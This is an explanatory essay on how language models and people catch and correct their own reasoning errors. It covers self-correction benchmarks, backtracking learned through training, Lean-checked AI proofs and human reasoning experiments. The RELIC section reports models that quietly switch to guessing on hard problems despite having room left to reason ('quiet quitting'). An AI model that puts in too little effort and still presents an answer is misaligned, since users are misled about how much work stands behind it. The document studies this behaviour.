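Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where a second look had a reasonable chance of helping. One was SAT, in which the model has to set a number of variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Checking a solution only means going down the list. The team also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. Their counts of changed answers give the shares that go into the formula:

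| Task and model | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | 1% | 82.9% |
| BBEH open questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
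| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

The models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one on SAT, presumably because a correct solution satisfies every condition when the model rechecks it. On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, where it had no such check, Haiku changed nearly two in five of its right answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a large number of its exam answers, but its score rose by only about one point, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

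A model can also change its answer just because it was asked to review it. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to several words on the table and away from others. When asked to review its clue, Haiku replaced it on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models' scores rose, so the problem may be specific to Haiku.

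To find out what makes a task suitable for revision, the team had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each type of BBEH question for how much reasoning it takes and how easy its answers are to verify. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings, at 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for verifiability. Film recommendations, which scored low on both, gained little or got worse. Revision should therefore improve the dates in the traveller's itinerary more than the choice of restaurants, provided the model compares the dates at all.

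Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with single first answers. They did not test whether making several fresh attempts and taking a vote would have done better for the same money, which is what a user would want to know for most of these tasks.

### How models learned to backtrack

Reasoning models do much of their revising unprompted, by rechecking and backtracking in their notes. The best-documented case of a model learning this is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025. Its developers gave a language model mathematics and programming problems, without any worked examples of reasoning, and scored it on whether the final answer was right and the reply followed the required format.

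For each problem the model made a group of attempts, and training compared every attempt with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

Training then makes the tokens of an attempt more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong answers 0. The right attempts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If the right attempts contain more rechecking than the wrong ones, rechecking becomes more common on later problems. During training, R1-Zero's notes grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its accuracy on a competition mathematics test rose from about 16% to over 70%.

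The model made the mistakes in these attempts itself, which is probably why this training works better than the training Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried. They planted mistakes in the training text and found that their models still missed most natural ones.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues showed this in 2025 with two small models trained to play a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The Qwen model sometimes checked its work and backtracked before training, and it improved a lot. The Llama model rarely did either and soon stopped improving. It caught up when it was first trained on examples of checking and backtracking. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as those with right ones, so the habit of checking seems to have mattered more than whether the answers were right.

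The method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a check that caught a mistake gets the same credit as one that only repeated a correct sum. Training this way can easily produce notes full of useless checks.

### Second thoughts that change nothing

Many of the later steps in a model's reasoning seem to have no effect on its answer. In 2025, Liwei Kang and colleagues examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first arriving at an answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. This further reflection mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely changed it. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that most changes to the numbers in later reasoning leave the answer as it was.

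A model can confirm most of its candidate answers and still check them well. If 90% of the candidates are right, a perfect checker would confirm 90% of them. The important measure is how often the model changes wrong answers, which is hard to see in a count of all reflections when most candidates are right.

The study also leaves out backtracking before the first candidate answer, when a model drops an approach that isn't working. Some evidence suggests that this earlier backtracking is what helps. When Kang and colleagues trained models on notes with more reflection, the models mainly became better at getting their first candidate right and improved much less at correcting wrong ones.

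### Shorter notes on harder problems

A generous limit on thinking helps only if the model uses it. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models a grammar (a list of replacement rules) and asked whether the rules could produce a given string of symbols. One rule might replace S with A followed by B, and another might replace C with the symbol t43. The team generated 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each of these two kinds, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

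The standard way of solving this takes work that grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long needs eight times the work. A model could do it in principle by writing enough notes. The models' notes got longer as the strings did, but only up to around 12 symbols for OpenAI's o3 and fewer for the other models compared. Beyond that, the notes got shorter. Even at their longest, they used only about a tenth of the permitted length. Accuracy fell to near chance on the largest grammars. Overall, o3 got 70% right and GPT-4.1 got 54%, where guessing would get 50%.

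Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort GPT-4.1's visible reasoning into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on things like the length of the string. The attempts to apply the rules became rarer at about the point where the reasoning stopped getting longer. OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, but its token counts follow the same curve, so they infer that o3 also began to guess. They call this switch to guessing "quiet quitting".

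The models' accuracy fell, which wouldn't have happened if their notes were shorter because they had found a good shortcut. Such a shortcut is possible, since a long random string may contain something that obviously breaks the rules.

The team tested the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so the results don't show how much effort a late-2026 model would put into the same strings. They show that a reasoning model may give a wrong answer because it put in too little effort, even when it had plenty of room left to reason. OpenAI's newest models can work on one problem for hours, and their most impressive results have been in a field where a computer can check the answer.

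### Checks from outside

An outside check changes what a poor attempt is worth. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time it tries, its attempts are independent, and a checker recognises a right answer without fail. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.05$, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts is right is 64%. Without the checker, a user would see perhaps one right answer among nineteen wrong ones, with no way to tell which it was. A vote would help only if the wrong answers all differed from one another.

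Outside checks are imperfect in different ways. Running a program against tests catches only the faults that the tests cover. If the same model wrote the program and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the request, and the program will pass.

Search engines and other tools bring in facts that the model lacks. The clearest evidence in CorrectBench that this helps comes from Reflexion, a method that Tie and colleagues ran with and without tools. Reflexion raised the average score on all six tests by 2 to 8 points with tools, but lowered it on five of them by 10 to 19 points without. Outside evidence also seems to protect right answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 4–6% of its right answers to wrong ones when it revised with a method that looks up sources, compared with 7–8% when it relied on its own questions. But tools don't always help, and CRITIC, another method that uses them,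 lowered the average score on school maths by 9 points.

A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If a share $e$ of answers are wrong and the first check misses a share $m_1$ of them, the share still wrong after a second check is

$$e\times m_1\times m_{2\mid 1}$$

where $m_{2\mid 1}$ is the share of the mistakes missed by the first check that the second misses too. Say that 10% of answers are wrong and each checker, on its own, misses 40% of the mistakes. Two checkers with unrelated weaknesses would leave 1.6% wrong. If the second one shares most of the first one's weaknesses and misses 90% of what got past it, 3.6% remain wrong. Models trained on much the same text are likely to be closer to the second case. A new conversation does remove one problem, the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured.

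A proof checker is the strictest of these. Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Writing proofs in Lean used to be very laborious. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, reports that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers in Lean, and gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow.

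All of these checks are better at finding false statements than missing ones. A test or a formal theorem checks the work against a requirement that somebody has written down. The man who asked for an itinerary wrote no requirement about his passport, so a model would first have to think of looking up the entry rules.

### The October 2026 release

In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems set by specialists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By October, the company had far more proofs than experts could review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial results on 372 open problems.

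OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent progress on roughly 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that, by OpenAI's breakdown, 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. That makes about 230 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. This is much lower than the 45% OpenAI had reported for an earlier set of problems, but these were major open problems, and systematic runs over the Erdős problems in March had solved only 1–2%. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which had dominated the most famous AI proofs until August.

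Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot subscription. That average covers only the successes. If the failures took just as long, the total comes to about 32 hours of thinking for each problem with some progress.

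The release is strong evidence of depth. In the spring, models had managed three or four pages at most, and one of the October papers runs to 199. It proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis: the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Lean accepted the proof, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. The theorem takes up nine lines of Lean and uses the definition of the zeta function from the standard library, so it would be hard to slip in a different statement. (OpenAI did not get this result by its usual procedure, so three hours is probably a poor guide to what it took.)

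In a proof that long, even a low rate of uncorrected errors would probably make the whole wrong. If it had 2,000 dependent steps (the number is a guess) and each were right 99.9% of the time, the whole proof would be right only 14% of the time. Given how reasoning models work, it is much more likely that the model found and repaired many of its errors along the way than that its error rate per step was extremely low. This may surprise people who have seen models fail to correct their answers to school maths problems, but those failures came mostly from older or smaller models, often working without long reasoning.

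The proofs in the release also build on one another. A 62-page paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so the chain of inferences extends well beyond one paper, and a mistake in either result would break it.

### What the proof checker covered

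About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. Leech and colleagues count 42% with a complete formal proof. Lean code does not always check a paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. OpenAI had never said that this code did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

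If the code does state the main theorem and Lean accepts it, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement or the definitions behind it don't match the paper's meaning. Someone has to check that they do. Xena describes tests for code written by AI and reports that, by mid-November, nobody had systematically applied them to the OpenAI release. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let it accept a false proof, but such a bug is much less likely to cause trouble than an incorrect definition.

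In a later result, a formal check settled the question without covering every claim. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof of one. The six papers also make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accepted proof covers only the one.

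### The sign error

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. None of the three had Lean code.

A sign error is easy to fix once someone points it out, but a model rereading its proof can easily miss it because every later line may follow correctly from the wrong sign. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty line. This error survived hours of reasoning by one of the strongest models in existence and whatever review OpenAI carried out before publication, then spread to two further papers. The same model had written long proofs without a fatal mistake, so one system can produce deep work and an elementary undetected error in the same week.

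The frequency of such errors is harder to estimate. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, which is 0.4% of the total, or about 0.8% of the papers without Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The counts of withdrawals and repairs are both minimums, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

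Some papers may lack Lean code because nobody has written it yet, and OpenAI said that it would add more. Others may lack it because an attempt ran into a gap in the proof. The most useful number would be how often formalising a finished paper revealed a mistake, since that would measure the naturally occurring errors the model missed in its own work, using a checker that doesn't share its weaknesses. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, too few to show how often the model caught its own mistakes before it finished.

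Human readers are unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Blog posts from 2026* (2026) describes conversations with mathematicians, most of whom were in no particular rush to read the papers as of mid-November. Some were debating whether anyone needed to. If few more papers are withdrawn, that may be partly because few people are checking them.

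## How people reason at first glance and on reflection

A friend planning the same trip might have forgotten the passport too. People often know two facts without noticing what follows from them, which is a problem for logicians trying to describe knowledge mathematically.

### Logical omniscience

In epistemic logic, the branch of logic concerned with knowledge and belief, $K_c\,p$ means that person $c$ knows that $p$. The standard systems assume that $c$ knows every theorem of the logic, and that

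$$K_c(p\to q)\to(K_c\,p\to K_c\,q)$$

Someone who knows that $p$ implies $q$, and who also knows $p$, knows $q$. If $q$ follows logically from $p$, then "if $p$, then $q$" is a theorem, so the person knows it, and if they know $p$ they must also know $q$. The same argument applies to whatever follows from $q$, and so on without end. By this reasoning, a child who has learned the rules of chess would already know whether White can always force a win.

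Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes it as the main complaint against the field. In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, Jaakko Hintikka wrote that we can't infer that someone who knows $p$ also knows $q$ just because $q$ follows from $p$, since "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". He later suggested that people count some impossible situations as possible because they lack the resources to detect the contradictions in them.

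Another reply, awareness logic, distinguishes implicit from explicit knowledge. A person implicitly knows everything that follows from what she knows, but explicitly knows only the parts she is aware of. The forgetful friend implicitly knows that the officer will turn the man away, but never thinks of it. A model's answer can miss an implication in much the same way.

People and language models both miss implications, because any reasoner with limited time will miss nearly all of them. Most are not worth finding, so it is more useful to compare how often each misses the ones that matter and how much extra time helps.

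### Two answers to the same question

Psychologists often distinguish quick, effortless thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). In the standard account, people reach an answer by quick thinking and sometimes correct it by slow thinking. Valerie Thompson and colleagues tested this in 2011 with the two-response method. People gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the question again and took as long as they liked over a second answer. They hardly ever changed their minds, but nothing had stopped them from thinking carefully before the first answer.

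Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, made this far harder. They ran four experiments with 419 people in total, using two kinds of problem. In one, people read that a study included 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and that a randomly chosen participant was funny. They then judged whether that person was more likely to be a clown or an accountant. The stereotype suggests a clown, but accountants outnumber clowns 199 to 1. In the other kind, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. For example, it is true that roses are flowers, but this does not follow from the premises that all flowers need water and that roses need water.

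The first experiment only asked people to hurry. The second gave them 3 seconds, about as long as other people had needed just to read the question and click on an answer. The third had them memorise a pattern of four dots while they answered, to keep their working memory busy. The fourth combined the time limit with the dots, and kept the dots for the second answer too. The results were similar in all four:

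| Average over four experiments | Clowns and accountants | Premises and conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong both times | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Accuracy rose from 33% to 40% on the first kind of problem and from 46% to 48% on the second. By the measures used for models that revise their answers, people corrected 15% of their wrong answers on the first kind and 11% on the second, and changed 10% and 8% of their right answers to wrong ones. Of the final answers that were right, 75% on the first kind and 88% on the second had been right from the start. This fits poorly with the standard account, in which most right answers should come from correcting a wrong one.

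Some of those first answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had only two options. Bago and De Neys reply that people did much better on control problems, where the tempting answer is also the right one. Their first answers to these were right 93% and 77% of the time, so they can't all have been guessing. We can estimate the role of luck by assuming that every first answer comes from logic, the tempting belief or a coin toss, in the same proportions on the control problems as on the original ones. Logic then accounts for about 26 of the 33 percentage points on clowns and accountants, but only about 23 of the 46 on the other problems. This crude model suggests that luck accounts for quite a lot of the 88% figure.

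The clown problem also takes very little reasoning, since someone who just picks the larger group gets it right. So the experiments are good evidence that people can make a short inference almost at once, but they provide no evidence about chains of five or six steps.

People who stuck to their first answer were very confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who later changed it had been less confident, and they spent longer on the second answer. Doubt seems to prompt people to think again, which doesn't help anyone who is confidently wrong. Theron found something similar in models, whose stated confidence was about as high at their first wrong step as at their correct ones.

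### The closest match to a model's quick answer

The two-response method is the nearest human equivalent to testing a model with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning can make a very large difference to a model's answers. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes starting DeepSeek-R1's reply with "The answer is:", so that the model had to answer immediately. On a competition problem whose answer is 211, the model consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25. This problem needs far more steps than the one about the clowns.

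A model's quick and reasoned answers normally come from separate runs, so the first can't bias the second. A person remembers her first answer, which makes her second partly a test of revision. People also don't have to use the extra time they are given, and most in these experiments used little of it, whereas a reasoning model with its reasoning switched on will often write thousands of tokens. A small gain from the second answer may therefore mean that people did little careful thinking, much as some models wrote shorter notes when Petty and colleagues gave them longer strings. It doesn't show that careful thinking does people little good.

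### One's own argument under someone else's name

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) changed who participants thought had written an argument, rather than giving them more time. In the second experiment, 174 people gave quick answers to five logic problems with five options each. They then wrote an argument for each answer and could change the answer. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing the arguments had mostly helped them justify the answers they had already given.

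Next, the participants saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant. On one problem, the experimenters falsely told each person that she had given a different answer, and presented her real answer and argument as the other participant's.

Afterwards, 46% said that they had noticed something of the kind. Of the rest, 58% rejected their own argument. They rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 43% of those for right ones, so they were not just being harsh. The share who answered this problem correctly rose from 43% to 64%. An earlier experiment with 237 people, which did not include a quick first answer, gave very similar results.

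The set-up helped the participants, though, because whenever a person's real answer was wrong, the experimenters attributed the right one to her. She then only had to choose between a bad argument and a correct answer. Someone who always stood by the attributed answer would have rejected all her own arguments, right or wrong, so the gap between 69% and 43% is better evidence of good judgement than the 58%. The results also leave out people who noticed the trick, and those who had solved the problem correctly were twice as likely to notice it. The results therefore describe the weaker reasoners more than the stronger ones.

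This closely resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured in *Self-Correction Bench*. People and models both let errors stand in their own work that they would reject in someone else's, so failing to correct an error is weak evidence that they can't detect it.

The similarity doesn't go much further, because a change of author seems to help models less than it helped people. Trouche and colleagues used mistakes that the participants had made themselves, and the participants still rejected most of their own bad arguments. Most of Tsui's mistakes were planted. When he used natural mistakes from small models, the models rarely corrected them, even when they appeared in the user's message.

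The cause also seems to differ between people and models. Trouche and colleagues changed what people believed about who had written the argument. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written some code hardly affected its rating, while the position of the code in the conversation mattered a lot. To explain why people are so lenient with themselves, Trouche and colleagues favour Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that reasoning works best in discussion. It is often sensible to open a conversation with a weak argument, because the other person will point out its flaws and one can then improve it. Other people's arguments are worth checking carefully, because accepting a bad one can be harmful. This may well be true of people, but it can't be why a language model overlooks its own mistakes. Tsui's explanation, that models have seen few examples of writers interrupting and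 correcting themselves, fits models better.

### How well people can explain things

People also overrate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower.

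Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of their studies put the drop at about half a standard deviation. People overrated their knowledge much less for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. People usually notice at once when they have forgotten the capital of a country, but they can use a zip every day without finding out that they don't know what joins the teeth.

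Gaviria and Corredor tested whether the illusion comes from judging in a hurry. They asked 255 students how well they understood events in their country's history, and gave some of them memory tasks and a time limit while they answered. This had no direct effect on the size of the illusion, so lack of time to think doesn't seem to be the main reason people overrate their understanding. They find the gaps in their understanding when they have to write the steps down.

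Expertise does not protect people from this illusion either. Graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own degree, but not how well they can explain everyday topics. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake information they can easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge, and predicts that the illusion will grow as such help becomes easier to get. This prediction is plausible, but it is not a measured result.

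### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost 1.10 by itself. If the ball costs $x$, then

$$x+(x+1.00)=1.10$$

and $x$ is 5 cents. This is one of three problems in the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Another concerns lily pads that double in area every day and cover a lake after 48 days. They cover half of it after 47 days, not 24.

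In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave models 150 new versions of these problems. The smallest models mostly wrote nonsense. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer 86.7% of the time and the right one 5.3%. The study also used 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3 replied that they were on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes. When tested separately, it had the knowledge needed to correct the assumption in all 50 questions, but it did so in only 26% of them and missed the implication in the rest.

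GPT-4 got 98.6% of the reflection problems right in the published version of the study, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023). The ChatGPT models stayed accurate even when they could not write out their reasoning. The figures changed between versions. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), a summary from Stanford University, reports that GPT-4 solved nearly 80% with written reasoning and that fewer than 40% of people solved such problems. GPT-4 did much better than people in both versions.

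These results made early models look very human, but on a wider range of problems their mistakes often differed from people's. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the wrong answers from the models it tested were not typical human mistakes. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of its responses. A model's answers can also change back and forth during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the open-weight model OLMo3-32B alternated between the tempting and the correct answers as training continued, while the 7-billion-parameter version mostly kept giving the tempting answers on the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems.

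Current models do well on many of the old tests. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, a study from June 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini took the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. They beat a human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. They were less reliable at judging how common certain kinds of words are, a task in which people are often misled by the examples that come to mind most easily.

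High scores on famous puzzles are poor evidence of reflection, however, because the answers are widely available online. Changing the numbers only partly solves this, since a model can learn the puzzle's form. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the trick from riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday, spends three days there and still leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which can be explained by counting the days.

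Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the real riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Models that could recite more of the riddles from memory did better on the real ones. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to get the altered version wrong.

The comparison is not quite fair because the models answered with their reasoning modes off and could add one sentence of explanation, while the people had no time limit. Still, a lack of time would not normally make the easier question harder, so it can't alone explain why the models did worse on the riddles without a trick. Even without written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly recognised when there was no trick, so not all models have this weakness.

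### Notes, drafts, breaks and colleagues

None of these experiments shows people at their best. A historian who spends a year on an article, or an engineer who checks a bridge, works under conditions that someone giving a quick answer does not have, and most of the benefit may come from those conditions.

Notes let people keep track of more than fits in working memory, which remembering a pattern of four dots is enough to burden. They also let people see their own wrong ideas. Frederick noticed from scribbles in the margin that people who solved his problems had often considered the tempting answer first. He didn't report how often, so we can't tell from this how people usually reach the right answer, but it is an example of people using notes to correct a mistake. A model's written reasoning serves much the same purposes as notes.

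Writing a draft forces people to supply the steps they thought they knew. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered this way that they couldn't explain how a zip works. A writer can then look up what is missing and rewrite the beginning in light of the end, which a chatbot that sends its first draft can't do.

A break may help an author read her draft as a stranger would. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, about half of the people failed to notice that an argument labelled as someone else's was one they had written minutes earlier. The false label was partly responsible, but after a week away from a draft an author may not need one. Starting a new conversation has a similar effect on a model and takes no time, but the model loses whatever it had worked out unless someone saved it.

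Colleagues bring knowledge that an author lacks and find mistakes that the author would miss. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) argues that most people's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. He thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand. Copies of one model can also divide up a task, but they are likely to have the same gaps, unlike a historian and a chemist.

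People also learn from the work itself. Someone who spends a month on a problem usually gets better at that kind of problem and keeps the skill. Models can do something similar within a prompt. When Hagendorff and Fabi put 45 solved examples in front of each question, GPT-3's score on their whole set of problems rose from 10.5% to 77.5%, almost as high as ChatGPT's. But the model's parameters didn't change, so without the examples it would have made the same mistakes as before, such as answering that the ball costs 10 cents.

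## Designing a fair comparison between models and people

The people and the models in these experiments rarely worked under the same conditions. In the riddle study, for example, only the people had time to think. The side that does worse in such a test may lack the ability or may have had no chance to show it.

### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to this problem. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when someone tests it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. If she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, she lacks the knowledge.

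Psychologists who study infants routinely have to separate what babies know from what they can physically do. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers show them an object floating in the air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect things to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn a language than their inability to speak.

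Firestone's examples for machines come from image recognition. One program, which could only choose labels from a fixed list, labelled a patch of visual noise "crossword puzzle". The label looks absurd to people, who would describe the patch as stripes on a swirling background, but when they had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the program more often than chance would explain. In another case, changes to a picture too small for people to see made programs misclassify a cat as a dog. Researchers then put a model of the human retina in front of the programs, and the changes that still caused the error gave the cat doglike features. People who saw these pictures briefly also took the cat for a dog.

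Giving models and people different tasks sometimes makes the comparison better. Experimenters similarly reward rats with water and adults with money, because money would not motivate rats and using it for both would make the experiment useless.

In one of Firestone's examples, nine image-recognition networks of the time were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain this difference, so it probably reflected a real limit of those networks.

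### Results that changed with the conditions

Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, found in 2022 that a language model's apparent weakness with nested sentences came from the test. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", for example, "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" with "man". Earlier researchers had concluded that people handle such sentences more reliably than models do, but the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had seen only the test sentences.

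Lampinen put a short prompt before the test sentences, with much less material than the people had received in training. Large models then consistently did better than the people had, and could handle deeper nesting than had been tested on people. He also re-examined the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The original comparison had therefore given people practice that the models didn't get.

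In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured how much the form of a test matters. They tested each ability in two ways on 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, none of them trained for chat. One ability was solving problems like the bat and the ball: if a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together, and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat, how much does the coat cost? In the demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding version, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer, 1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, 3. For grammar, the demanding version required the model to say which of two sentences was more correct, while in the other the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences.

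For tests scored as right or wrong, they measured the difference in log odds, which they call the demand gap:

$$G=\log\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}}-\log\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is accuracy on the less demanding version and $p_{\text{high}}$ accuracy on the more demanding one. A model that scores 80% and 50% has a gap of 1.39, and one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of 0.75. (These scores are invented.)

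The gap was larger in smaller models. This effect of size was statistically significant for number analogies, predicting the last word of a passage and, only just, grammar ($p=0.046$), but not for the problems about prices. They also tested analogies and word prediction in one model, OLMo 7B, at ten stages of its training. Both abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests. A researcher who used only the demanding tests could therefore conclude that an ability appears suddenly at a certain size, when part of the change was in the model's capacity to cope with the test.

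A less demanding test can also be too lenient. On the price problems, the small models passed because they gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one. But they gave other, odd answers a much higher probability than either, and few people would call that solving the problem.

Hu and Frank call a demand incidental if it is unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure, so we can't say which demands are incidental until we decide what to measure. The man with the expiring passport asked for an itinerary, so the model had to think of entry rules without being prompted. Thinking of them is an incidental demand if we want to know whether the model can compare two dates, and we should then ask about the passport directly. If we want to know whether it notices what its facts imply, thinking of the rule unprompted is the ability we are testing, and a direct question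 would give the answer away.

### Conditions to match or report

The table lists conditions that often differ between models and people, with a typical imbalance for each. Most of these imbalances can also occur in reverse.

| Condition | Typical imbalance | Side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Time or computation | The model answers at once and the expert has a week | People |
| Notes and tools | The model can search and run code, and people have only their heads | Model |
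| Drafts | The writer revises her essay and the model sends its first reply | People |
| Attempts | The best of many model answers against one human answer | Model |
| Knowledge given | Employees know the project and the model sees only the prompt | People |
| Instructions | People get an explanation and practice, the model a bare question | People |
| Incentives | A flat fee per question rewards people for rushing | Model |
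| Human sample | Crowd workers answer specialist questions | Model |
| Earlier exposure | The questions were online before the model's training | Model |
| Grading | Graders know who wrote each answer | Whichever side they prefer |

Giving a model and a person equal time favours the model, because it reads and writes much faster and can produce far more notes and drafts in an hour. Equal cost also favours the model if its computation is cheap, and an equal number of words favours whichever side needs fewer words to think. No single choice is neutral, so a study should at least report the time, the cost and the length of the notes for both sides.

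*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, takes unusual care to give people a fair chance. It recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before seeing the exact task. Experts on the same task then had equal computation and time, and the same AI model wrote their code. They could not use AI to design the experiments or interpret the results.

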